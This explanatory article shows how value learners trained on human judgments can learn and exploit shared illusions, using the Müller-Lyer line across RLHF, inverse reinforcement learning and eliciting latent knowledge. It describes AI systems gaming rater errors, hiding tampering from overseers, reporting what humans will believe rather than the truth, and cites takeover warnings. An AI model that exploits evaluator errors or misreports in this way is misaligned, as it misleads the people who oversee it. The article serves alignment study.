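# Value Learners That Amplify Human Perceptual and Cognitive Illusions

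## What a value learner learns from mistaken judgments

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or reports and then acts on the inference. Examples include a recommender that picks videos from someone's viewing history and a chatbot trained on people's ratings of its answers. The approach relies on human judgments carrying information about what people want, which they do, but they also contain mistakes. Random mistakes average out in a large sample, but mistakes that nearly everyone makes in the same direction do not. An illusion is a judgment that departs from the facts in the same direction for most people and often persists after they learn about it. The word fits perception best, but it also applies to memory and reasoning. A learner that predicts such judgments well has learned the mistake along with the preference. If it then acts to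 obtain favourable judgments, it may end up producing whatever causes the mistake.

### The finned line

In 1889 the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer published a figure that still appears in most psychology textbooks. A line looks longer when short fins spread outward from its ends, and shorter when the fins fold back over it like arrowheads. Suppose that people judge a line with full outward fins to be 20% longer than it is, and that the error grows in step with the fins. Write L for the true length in centimetres and f for the size of the fins, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Then

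judged length = L(1 + 0.2f).

A customer wants the longest line that a budget of 100 will buy. Line costs 1 per centimetre and full fins cost 10. The honest answer is to spend everything on line: 100 cm, no fins, which the customer correctly judges to be 100. Now give the budget to a value learner that has studied thousands of length judgments and picks whatever will get the highest one. After paying for fins it can afford 100 − 10f centimetres, so the judged length is

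(100 − 10f)(1 + 0.2f) = 100 + 10f − 2f²,

which rises all the way from f = 0 to f = 1. The learner buys 90 cm of line with full fins. The customer judges it to be 108, and goes home happier with a line 10 cm shorter. The learner has not malfunctioned. Its formula for judged length is correct, and more data would confirm it.

The 20% is illustrative and on the high side. Mundy (2014), in *Testing day*, had 306 students adjust a plain line until it matched a finned one. In the group that did nothing beforehand, the error grew by 0.158 pixels for each degree the fins opened outward. If the error is about zero when the fins are at right angles to the line, the widest fins added some 12 pixels to figures that averaged about 165, or roughly 7%. In *Global and local perceptual style, field-independence, and central coherence*, a plain line spanning 7.7 degrees of the visual field looked as long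 as a finned line spanning 7.3, which implies an error of about 5%. In 1963, Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits compared sixteen groups of people around the world and found average errors from 1.4% to 20.3%, though later researchers have disputed the methods behind that spread.

If the illusion added 7% to a line's apparent length, the learner in the example would leave off fins that took 10 cm from the line, because they would seem to add less than that. If the fins took only 2 cm, the learner would add them again, since a 98 cm line with fins would look almost 105 cm long. The choice depends on how large the illusion is relative to the resources needed to produce it, and fins need only a few strokes of ink.

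The straight-line term 0.2f is also a simplification. Dewar (1967), in *Stimulus Determinants of the Magnitude of the Mueller-Lyer Illusion*, asked 160 students to slide the middle arrowhead of a 20 cm figure until the two halves looked equal. The average error rose roughly linearly with fin length, from 5.1 mm with 1 cm fins to 8.9 mm with 4 cm fins. The shortest fins produced more than half the error of the longest, so the error was not proportional to fin length. A learner dealing with real people could therefore get much of the benefit from short fins. Dewar also found that the error shrank with practice.

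### Three things the learner could aim at

The learner could aim at a line's actual length in centimetres, the length the customer reports when asked, or the length the customer would report if not deceived. For the customer above, the actual length and the undeceived answer both favour the plain 100 cm line, and only the customer's report favours the other.

The grouping changes if the customer is a shopkeeper who wants the line on her sign to look long from across the street. Even after measuring the lines with a ruler, she will still choose the finned one. Her undeceived answer now agrees with her report, and a learner that chose by measured length would fail her. The right target depends on what she wants the line for, and can't be determined from the line or her eyesight.

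With AI systems, the gap between report and fact can be hard to see from outside. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, gives an example of misalignment in which a system's confident answers stand up to human scrutiny even though the system knows, in a broad sense of the word, that they are wrong. The gap in this case is between human approval of the answers (the report) and their correctness (the fact).

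Often no measurement can show whether a judgment is mistaken, as a ruler can for the length of a line. In an interview for *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018), the AI researcher Owain Evans described someone who has promised to clean the house but gets a last-minute invitation to a party and cannot resist. This may be a lapse, or the person may value living for the moment. Reasonable people will disagree about what the party-goer would say with a clear head.

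The wording of a question can also determine which target a rating measures. In *Acute technostress, schizotypal traits, and visual illusion perception in the general population*, Le, Chouinard and colleagues (2026) warned their 35 participants: "These illusions will trick your eyes!" The Müller-Lyer illusion stayed very strong, averaging about two and a half standard deviations above zero. But the researchers had asked participants to match how long the lines looked. The result shows that the illusion persists despite a warning, but not whether the same people would have corrected for it if asked how long the lines were.

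### Bias and noise

Random error in judgment, or noise, averages out as data accumulate, but systematic error, or bias, does not. Illusions mostly produce bias. Jastrzębowska, Ozkirli and colleagues (2026), in *Is there a neural common factor for visual illusions?*, had 30 volunteers make each adjustment twice across 13 illusions. A person's two settings agreed strongly for every illusion except one that involves shades of grey. In the illusions of size, angle and shade, people generally set the figure too large when adjusting one part and too small when adjusting the other, as expected from the illusion.

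The illusion can vary in size even when its direction stays the same. Some of Mundy's students first spent five minutes looking at large letters made of small ones. Those who read out the large letters then showed an illusion about 60% stronger than those who read out the small ones. An engineer who took a standard percentage off every finned line would therefore not reliably correct the customers' judgments without knowing what they had just been looking at.

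### Reward models, RLHF and the two parameters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the main ways human judgments get into chatbots. Developers start with a language model that already writes fluent text and have it produce two or more answers to the same prompt. An annotator, a person who rates or compares AI outputs to produce training data, picks the best one. From many such comparisons, the developers fit a reward model, usually another neural network, which gives any answer a single score that predicts how well people would like it. Then they train the language model, by trial and error, to write answers that score highly. The reward model replaces the annotators here because they could never read the huge number of answers involved, and its scores reflect any consistent errors the annotators made.

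To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r_A − r_B))).

Here r_A and r_B are the scores, and β is the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably a person's choices are assumed to follow their true scores. At β = 0, people are equally likely to pick either option. If the scores differ by 1, people pick the better option 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula depends only on the product of β and the score gap, so doubling β while halving every score leaves the predictions unchanged. Developers tend to set β to 1 and let the fitting determine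 the scale of the scores.

β can represent how careless annotators are, but not a tendency to err in a particular direction. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two lines, the plain 100 cm one and the finned 90 cm one, with β at 0.1 per centimetre. If they were merely careless about true length, they would pick the finned line 27% of the time. Under the illusion, the finned line looks 8 cm longer when it is actually 10 cm shorter, and they pick it 69% of the time. No positive β can reconcile that majority with the true lengths, because every positive β gives the shorter line less than half the votes. Collecting more comparisons makes the 69% estimate more precise without correcting the error. Its standard error falls from about 5 percentage points with 100 comparisons to about half a point with 10,000. The reward model, with β set to 1, scores the finned line 0.8 higher than the plain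 one.

The other parameter belongs to the training. Developers seldom let a model chase the score without limit. They usually add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, and the optimisation pressure η measures how weak that penalty is, or in other words how hard they push the model towards high reward. In the standard set-up the ideal result has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(η × score).

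At η = 0, training doesn't change the model. As η grows, the model gives the highest-scoring answer more often, until it almost never gives any other. For example, a model might initially propose the finned line 10% of the time and the plain line otherwise. After training on the 0.8 gap, with the same 69 to 31 split among annotators in each case, it proposes the finned line 20% of the time at η = 1, 86% at η = 5, and almost always at η = 10.

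Some papers also write β for η or its inverse, because both parameters multiply a score inside an exponential. But β is a claim about the people who supplied the data, while η is chosen by whoever trains the model.

### Three meanings of amplification

Researchers use "amplification" for several effects, each of which needs different evidence. One is a bias that is larger in the AI than in its data. For example, if customers overrate finned lines by 20%, a badly fitted learner might value the fins as if they added 30%. Researchers can detect this by comparing the model's errors with the annotators'.

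Amplification can also come from searching for the cases where people err most. For example, if one line in ten in the shop used to have full fins, customers might have overestimated their purchases by 2% on average. Once the learner does the buying, every line has full fins and the average error is 20%. The customers' eyesight hasn't changed and the learner models it accurately, so checking the model against its data would find nothing wrong. The same thing happens in the worked example.

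Finally, an AI can make people more biased. Customers who see only finned lines might come to overrate them by 25%. Detecting this change would require testing the customers before and after they see the lines.

### Where the idea came from

In 2015 Paul Christiano, who later helped develop RLHF, posed the "easy goal inference problem". An AI has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thought that even this version of the problem was wide open. He pointed out that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets the AI imitate that person perfectly. He called the error model "the main affair" because an AI can't do better than the human without a model of human mistakes to identify which parts of the human's behaviour to discard.

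The error models then in use were very simple. Some added random noise to the observations, and others assumed that people choose at random but favour better actions, which is the assumption that β expresses. Christiano granted that this works in narrow domains such as driving from one point to another, and he considered the general approach promising, but he doubted that it would work for designing a city or running a company. Judging models by their accuracy, as is usual in machine learning, could not solve the problem, because a model can be accurate without separating the good part of a decision from the bad.

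Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warned that a system that learns from human behaviour may mistake irrationalities for values and optimise for them. They built on an earlier proof that behaviour alone does not determine values, and added a simulated video recommender. Their recommendation is in tension with Christiano's. If the error model matters most, the AI should learn human errors thoroughly. Gorman and Armstrong argue that a system that has learned those errors can exploit them and give nothing in return, so it is safer to teach it values directly than to teach it biases and have it deduce the values. The finned-line learner supports part of their worry. It has a precise model of how fins affect customers, and customers lose the 10 cm because it uses that model to get a high judgment. With a different goal, it could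 use the same model to discount the fins.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the bleakest version in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. Its twentieth point is that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so an AI that learns faithfully from their feedback learns an unfaithful description of what they prefer. He wrote that an AI that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised the rewards its operators assign would kill them. The finned line supports the claim about learning, but the conclusion that the operators would die also requires a very powerful optimiser and human errors large enough to make a disaster look like a success. The post *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* quotes the passage because its author could not see why it should hold.

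Christiano has since become more worried. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he and his host, Geoffrey Hinton, described RLHF as a temporary band-aid that rewards an AI for a high score rather than for real help.

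## Why choices alone cannot separate values from errors

A learner that watches someone buy the finned line sees the purchase but not the reason for it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that the learner cannot work out the reason, however long it watches, unless it starts with some idea of how people go wrong. Their proof, which Gorman and Armstrong later built on, is about inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program infers someone's goals from their behaviour.

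### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward R gives every action in every situation a number from −1 to 1, according to how much the person wants it. The planner p turns a reward into behaviour, and contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. The result is the policy π, a complete list of what the person would do in each situation:

p(R) = π.

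The learner has to infer p and R from π. To make this as easy as possible, the proof assumes the learner already knows π perfectly, so it could learn nothing from more observation.

Suppose a customer picks the finned 90 cm line over the plain 100 cm one. She may want length and misjudge it, or she may see the lengths correctly and like fins. She may also see them correctly and want the shorter line. If she then picks a plain 100 cm line over a plain 90 cm one, that rules out the last explanation. But she could still dislike length and have a planner that always picks whatever looks worst to her, which would choose the finned line because it looks longer. No further purchase could rule this out, because she would make the same choices if she wanted length and picked whatever looked best.

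The same construction works for any reward R, even one that values only the colour of the shopkeeper's hat. If the planner p ignores the reward and always produces the customer's policy π, then p(R) = π. The pair (p, R) therefore fits everything the customer does, so the learner can't rule out any reward.

Acting on the wrong reward can lead to high regret, which is how much worse a policy does, by a given reward, than the best available policy. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound from Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the learner does, there is some reward by which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. In a shop with only two lines, scored from −1 to 1, the largest possible regret is 2. A learner that always buys the finned line could reach it, because the customer might score that line −1 and the plain one 1. If the learner chooses by tossing a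 coin, its expected regret is at most 1, and no other policy has a better worst case.

### Why simplicity does not help

A planner that ignores its reward looks contrived, and scientists who have many explanations for the same data usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. No pair can be much simpler than π itself, because anyone who has p and R can get π by applying one to the other. A pair that takes only a few lines of code to build from π is therefore about as simple as a pair can be. They describe three:

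- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner always produces π. The customer wants nothing and buys finned lines by reflex.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the customer does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward. She never makes mistakes, and an AI that served this reward would copy all her purchases.
- The reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward. She hates every choice she makes, and an AI that served this reward would avoid them all.

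Even if a learner somehow found the sensible account of the customer, simplicity would not favour it over its opposite. Write −p for the planner that does with any reward what p does with the negative of that reward. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

The program for the reversed pair is the original with two minus signs added. If the sensible account is that she wants length and misjudges it, the reversed account is that she dislikes length and picks the line that looks worst to her. An AI that accepted the reversed account would get her the shortest line it could.

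Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the three above. A full account of someone's biases would have to give the size of each one in each setting. For example, people change how much they will pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is informal, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If the conjecture is false, the sensible pair at best ties with the three absurd ones and with its own reversal. The results do depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character, but they would already need to know which pair is sensible.

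### What a normative assumption adds

A normative assumption is a premise about what counts as a value and what counts as an error. Behaviour alone cannot supply it. One example is the assumption that the customer chooses better with a ruler than without one. Under that assumption, if she switches to the plain line after measuring both, the learner can conclude that she wanted the longer line. Without it, the switch is equally consistent with a customer who likes fins and gets confused by rulers.

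Assumptions of this kind also make other choices informative. Suppose the learner assumes that the customer cares only about length and perhaps fins, and that fins make a line look at most 20% longer. A finned 80 cm line then looks at most 96 cm long. If she regularly picks it over a plain 100 cm line, the illusion can't explain her choice, so she must like the fins.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their theorem applies to people as well, so people, who work out one another's values every day, must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation. A friend who saw the customer hold the two lines side by side and ask for "the long one" would know at once what she wanted, and most other people would agree. Shared assumptions explain this agreement but don't show that it is correct, since people who shared a false assumption would agree just as readily. People also agree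 less than this example suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

Another possible source of evidence is the process that produces a choice. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money, or she may believe his hand is better and want to flatter him by losing. These opposite motives both lead her to call. Someone who could read the procedure in her head might see whether she judged her chances from the cards or from Bob's confident manner. But they would first have to know which parts of the procedure represented the cards and which represented Bob, and behaviour doesn't settle that either.

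In practice, most researchers assume that people choose well apart from random noise, and economists do much the same. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the two fields and finds that both treat people as maximising an expected reward given their beliefs, and that in both, several rewards can explain the same behaviour. The assumption can still be very useful. In what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application, engineers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer what travellers want from a route, and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16–24%. Christiano had granted that simple error models work in such cases, and most people are better at choosing a route than at judging the length of a finned line.

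### Learning the biases from data

A learner could try to discover a person's biases rather than assume them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. A learner that attributed this to a weakness for short-term pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

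The researchers simulated twelve kinds of people moving around small mazes in which some squares were worth more than others. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were too confident or too cautious about slipping. A neural network represented the planner, and the learner had to infer both the planner and the value of each square. The table shows how much of the available reward an AI collected when it acted on the inferred values, averaged over all twelve kinds of people. It also shows how well each method predicted the moves of an error-free person in new mazes.

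| What the learner started with | Reward collected | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| People are perfect planners | 67% | 61% |
| People are good planners with random noise | 80% | 60% |
| People's goals in some of the mazes | 90% | 62% |
| People are close to perfect, with biases to be learned | 86% | 64% |
| No assumption about how well people plan | 3% | 72% |

The method with the fewest assumptions predicted behaviour best, including that of short-sighted and overconfident people, but learned almost nothing about what people wanted. It collected the same 2.6% of the reward whichever kind of person it learned from, which suggests that the network attributed all of the behaviour to the planner and left the learned reward almost unchanged from its starting point. If so, it had found something close to the planner whose behaviour does not depend on the reward.

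Both methods that learned the biases successfully relied on a normative assumption, either that people are nearly rational or that some of their goals are already known. They also lost reward because the neural network's planning was inexact. For error-free people, an exact planner with the right model collected 98% of the reward, while the learned planners collected about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Better networks could reduce the loss, but the methods would still need a normative assumption.

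Other researchers have tried to learn one kind of error at a time. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes earlier work by Gong and Zhang, who inferred people's rewards together with their mistaken beliefs about the consequences of their actions. This is a narrower task than learning an unknown planner, because they assumed that people act sensibly on whatever they believe.

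### When the bias is known

A bias can help a learner that understands it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated drivers merging into traffic, with four possible sets of preferences. Drivers who planned far ahead merged between two other cars whatever they preferred, so watching them removed only 0.3% of the learner's uncertainty about their preferences. Among short-sighted drivers, those who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake and the rest merged, so watching the most short-sighted drivers removed half of the uncertainty. In a set of small random problems, every kind of irrationality tested was, at some strength, more informative than perfect rationality, except one based on how people perceive gains and losses.

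These results require the learner to know the bias. When it wrongly treated biased people as rational but noisy, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because she can't see the large one further away, and the learner will conclude that the two are worth about the same to her. But an approximate model was often enough. A learner that knew the kind of bias but not its strength still usually did much better than one that assumed noise.

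A more modest approach is to keep the noise model and adjust β, the rationality parameter. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, gave people a known goal, found the β that best explained their choices, and then used that β to infer unknown goals. Setting β too high hurt inference more than setting it too low. Suppose the learner is considering whether the customer cares only about length, and sees her buy the line that is 10 cm shorter. If β is 0.1 per centimetre, a person who cares only about length would do that 27% of the time, so the purchase is weak evidence against the hypothesis. If β is 1, she would do it about once in 22,000 times, so a single mistake is enough to make the learner reject the hypothesis even when it is true.

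Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β helped with simulated short-sighted people but not with simulated optimistic ones. For the finned line, it would only make the learner more cautious. If customers told to get the longest line mostly pick the shorter, finned one, the best-fitting non-negative β is zero. The learner would then treat their choices between those lines as coin tosses, so it wouldn't conclude that they like fins, but it wouldn't learn anything else from those choices either. Ghosal and colleagues also tested their method on seven people using awkward controls, and it worked better than a fixed β of 1, but awkward controls mostly cause the sort of error that β is meant to represent.

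### How accurate the model has to be

No model of human error will ever be perfect, and a nearly correct one can still give values that are far from correct, as Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Suppose the customer sets the length of her line on a continuous dial, and the learner sees her stop at 93.7 cm. She behaves almost exactly as the learner expects, except that if she had a certain unusual set of values, she would be a billion times more likely to stop within a tiny interval around 93.7. If the interval is small enough, this exception hardly affects her behaviour overall, so the learner's model of her is almost perfect. But stopping at 93.7 is overwhelming evidence that she has the unusual values, and the learner takes it as evidence for ordinary ones. Hong and colleagues showed that when choices are continuous,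 such a case exists for any set of observations, however small the error in the model.

They considered such cases unlikely, because the quirk has to be exactly where the learner happens to look. They also found a condition that excludes them, called strong log-concavity. As the value that the learner is trying to infer goes up, the logarithm of the probability of any given choice must curve downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. This means that a choice which has started to become less likely can't become more likely again later. If the condition holds both for the person and for the model, then

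expected squared error in the inferred value ≤ (2/c) × error in the model.

The model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from the true ones, averaged over the situations the person encounters.

The Bradley–Terry model meets the condition if the scores stay within fixed limits, so the finned line can illustrate the result. Suppose a learner is estimating how many centimetres of line the fins are worth to a customer who gives them no value. To her, the finned line looks 8 cm longer than the plain one. A learner that does not account for the illusion assumes the finned line looks 10 cm shorter to her, and concludes that the fins are worth 18 cm. If its engineers had allowed for an illusion of 15% instead of the true 20%, it would estimate 4.5 cm, so removing three-quarters of the error in the model would remove the same share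 of the error in the estimated value.

Hong and colleagues saw the same pattern in a computer game in which ten people tried to land a spacecraft and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The more closely the learner's model matched how these people played, the more accurately it inferred their goal. This was an easy test, though, because the learner had to infer only the position of the landing pad. The theorem also assumes that the data identify a single reward, which leaves out the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. The researchers also found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, and warned that anyone who relied on the bound in such a case could infer catastrophically wrong values without knowing it.

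Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate reached more pessimistic conclusions. They studied how far people can depart from the standard models before the inferred values go wrong, first in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), then in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), and at most length in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The noisy-rationality model tolerates several kinds of error, but none of the standard models tolerates even a slight mistake about how much people discount the future or what their actions lead to. On a scale where 1 is the greatest possible difference between two rewards, such a mistake can produce an error of 0.5, which means the inferred reward has almost nothing to do with the real one.

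Choices leave a person's reward ambiguous even when the learner has the right planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour determines a reward only up to a term that depends on the person's situation. Suppose that someone gets a reward of 900 for entering a shop and −1,000 for leaving it the next day. If she values tomorrow at 90% of today, the two cancel out, so her behaviour can't show whether they are part of her reward. This is harmless as long as the learner also uses 90%. If it uses 95%, each visit to the shop becomes a loss of 50, and larger rewards can make the loss arbitrarily large, even when the two percentages are almost equal.

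Hong and colleagues, however, proved that under certain conditions a small mistake about discounting causes only a small error in the inferred reward. The results are compatible because Skalse and Abate allow the person to have any reward, whereas Hong and colleagues consider a limited set of rewards that the data can tell apart. If the learner in the line shop considers only length and fins, it will never be misled by imaginary payments for entering and leaving, but it will also never find out that the customer cares about something else. The robustness comes from the engineers' normative assumption about what people could want.

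### People who are still learning

The work so far assumes that a person's behaviour is settled, but people often discover what they like as they go along. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines what an observer can infer while a person is still learning. If the observer assumes only that the person's average losses from bad choices shrink towards zero, it can find out which action she likes best in each situation, but nothing general about how she ranks the others. It would learn that the customer prefers the plain line, but not how much extra she would pay for it. The observer can get stronger guarantees if her choices follow the noisy-rational model at every stage. But to follow that model exactly, she would have to know precisely how good each option is, which is unlikely while she is still learning.

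In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider users who choose repeatedly between slot machines, learn the odds from the results they see, and tend to play the machines they believe are best. Some users misperceive the results in a fixed way, such as seeing one loss in five as a win. A machine that pays out half the time seems to them to pay out 60% of the time, so they behave exactly like unbiased users whose machine really does pay out 60% of the time. An observer that sees only which machines people play, and not the results, can do no better than guess which kind of user it is watching, however long it watches.

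Other users have confirmation bias, so they discount losses on a machine they already believe in and may get stuck on an inferior one for good. The observer can test for this bias by intervening. It makes the favoured machine lose many times in a row while the user keeps playing it, and then lets the user choose freely. Unbiased users switch machines, while biased users discount the losses and stay. If the user was confident enough in the machine initially, a long enough run of losses makes the test as reliable as the observer likes. Whether the observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching is still an open question.

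The test doesn't work for every bias. Someone who overlooks some of her wins but always notices a loss will react to a run of losses just as an unbiased person would. The test also depends on knowing what the users want. A person who keeps playing after a run of losses may like the machine. Biechy and colleagues can call her biased only because winning is all anyone cares about in their model.

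## Whether an accurate learner picks up the facts or the appearance

Even with sensible assumptions about how people go wrong, a learner still has to learn from human judgments. When people share an illusion, more data and a better network can help the learner predict those judgments more accurately while moving it further from the truth.

Suppose engineers show people 100 pairs of lines, ask which line in each pair is longer, and train a learner on the answers as labels. People are right about 95 pairs, but in the other five the shorter line has outward fins that make it look longer, and everyone picks it. A learner that reports the true lengths matches 95 of the labels, while one that predicts what people will say matches all 100. Engineers usually compare models on labels they held back from training. If those labels come from the same people, the second learner scores higher on those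 too.

If the five errors were random, the second learner would have no advantage, because nothing about the lines would show which pairs people had got wrong. A crude learner that can't detect the pattern will treat the errors as noise and report the actual lengths. As it improves, it will pick up the effect of the fins, and its score will rise from 95 to 100 because it now repeats people's wrong answers about finned lines.

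But a score of 100 doesn't show that the learner has a general model of human eyesight. It could fit the 100 labels equally well by measuring every line correctly and then adding 20% for fins. Such a learner would give the true answer on a different illusion, whereas one that simulated human vision would give the human answer.

### Direct translators and human simulators

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is the best-known account of this choice. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera's current view and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the AI carries out the plan. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the AI searches for plans whose videos they will like. Many plans are too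 complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form, so the engineers would like to ask it what is going on.

To do this, they add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train it on simple cases in which people can tell what happened. The reporter might become a direct translator, which finds the part of the calculations that represents the diamond's location and translates it into human terms. Or it might become a human simulator, which uses only the video and the plan to predict what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

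If people label every training case correctly, both reporters get perfect scores. If people mislabel a case, the human simulator scores higher because it copies the mistake. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside and propose training only on questions that people can answer with confidence. That would remove cases in which people are unsure, but people are usually confident about an illusion, so the five finned pairs would stay in the training data.

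### Would training favour the simpler reporter?

A human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, whereas a direct translator only has to locate a few concepts, so a learner that prefers simple solutions might settle on the translator. In the line example, however, a fact reporter that allows for 5% random slips gives the 100 labels a probability of about 1 in 420 million, while a perfect predictor of people gives them a probability close to 1. The standard rule counts each halving of probability as one extra bit of description, so the learner would choose the fact reporter only if its description were at least 29 bits shorter than the predictor's. With 10,000 labels in the same proportions, it would have to be nearly 2,900 bits shorter, or about 360 characters of text.

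A complete model of human vision would take far more than 360 characters, but a note that fins add 20% would take far fewer. Favoring simplicity could therefore rule out the general human simulator but still allow the learner that measures correctly and then adds the illusion.

Christiano and colleagues doubted that a preference for simplicity would reliably rule out even the general simulator. The length of the translator depends on how much the predictor's concepts differ from human ones. If the predictor represents the vault as atoms, the translator has to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond, so its description grows with the detail of the predictor, while the description of human reasoning stays the same size. A predictor that has learned from many people will also contain a model of them, which the reporter could use without adding much to its own length.

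They considered other ways to favour the translator. Engineers could penalise slow reporters, since the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator must reason from the evidence as a person would. This was one of their more hopeful ideas, but it works only if the training questions require hard enough reasoning. Engineers could also reward a reporter for relying on the predictor's early calculations, because the predictor will usually work out that a thief has taken the diamond before it works out what the camera will show. The counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once he has tampered with the camera, people are certain to believe that the diamond is safe, but he may or may not go on to take it. A reporter rewarded for using early calculations can use the ones up to that point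 and say that the diamond is safe.

Another proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a human simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a random seed to choose among the stories that fit the video. ARC wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so one plausible failure was enough to reject a proposal. Its counterexamples don't show how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

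Limited capacity gives some protection, because a learner that can't model people can't copy their errors. But this protection lasts only while the learner is less capable than its engineers could make it. Stopping the reporter from reading the predictor's model of people may not help, because the reporter could build its own.

Another objection is that training doesn't compare finished reporters and keep the one with the best score. A contribution to *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge (Burns, Ye, et al)*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that rewards strengthen whichever computations produced the rewarded answers, so a few misgraded answers need not select a system that exploits them. A network that had learned to measure lines from the 95 correct labels might go on measuring. This is a good reason not to assume that training will produce the human simulator. The objection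 is weaker for the fins, because every finned pair pushes the network in the same direction, and with enough of them it will probably learn to treat finned pairs as an exception.

### Perfect feedback and internal evidence

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that correcting every label would not guarantee an honest system, meaning one that accurately reports its beliefs. The paper considers an AI that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers can check an answer about temperature, but they have no measurement of sunshine, so they judge answers about sunshine from the other readings. Even if their judgments are all correct during training, the AI may have learned either to give its own best guess or to give the answer the developers would mark as correct. If a thermometer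 later jams at a high reading and only the AI can detect the fault, the two answers will differ.

The theorem shows that no training strategy that depends only on the AI's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even with perfect feedback. It resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result that the same human behaviour fits many combinations of values and errors. The theorem doesn't show that dishonesty is likely, and it doesn't rule out a guarantee from strategies that examine the model's internals.

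*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) extends ARC's approach by searching a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, for patterns that robustly point to the truth. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a talk about such work, describes a common finding in which a model answers about 70% of questions correctly, while a probe (a simple classifier that reads its activations) gets about 75%. The talk disputes the conclusion that the model knows the truth in the other 5% of cases and says something false anyway. The same gap could arise if, of all questions, the probe were right on 15% that the model got wrong and wrong on 10% that the model got right.

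A probe can also learn the illusion. If engineers train it on the 100 line labels, the best-fitting pattern will track what people say. They could avoid this by training only on pairs they had measured with a ruler, or by searching for patterns without labels. But without labels, they would need another way to tell what is true from what most people believe, since a model that predicts human text well is likely to represent both.

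*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to teach a language model the difference between the facts and the appearance. During training, engineers tell the model how reliable its evaluator is, from poor to good. In use, they ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator, in the hope that it already has the knowledge such an evaluator would reward. In the line shop, they would train the model on judgments made at a glance and judgments made with a ruler, each labeled as such. This would encourage the model to represent both the apparent length and the true one. But the model could also learn to simulate the most careful evaluator in its data and repeat that evaluator's errors.

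### Values that refer to a person's own model

The direct translator works only if the AI's model contains something for each human concept to refer to. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, called the difficulty of finding it the "pointers problem" in a 2020 post. People mostly value things they believe lie behind what they see and hear, such as a friend's happiness rather than the friend's smile. These things are variables in a person's own model of the world, and an AI has to work out what, if anything, they correspond to in its own.
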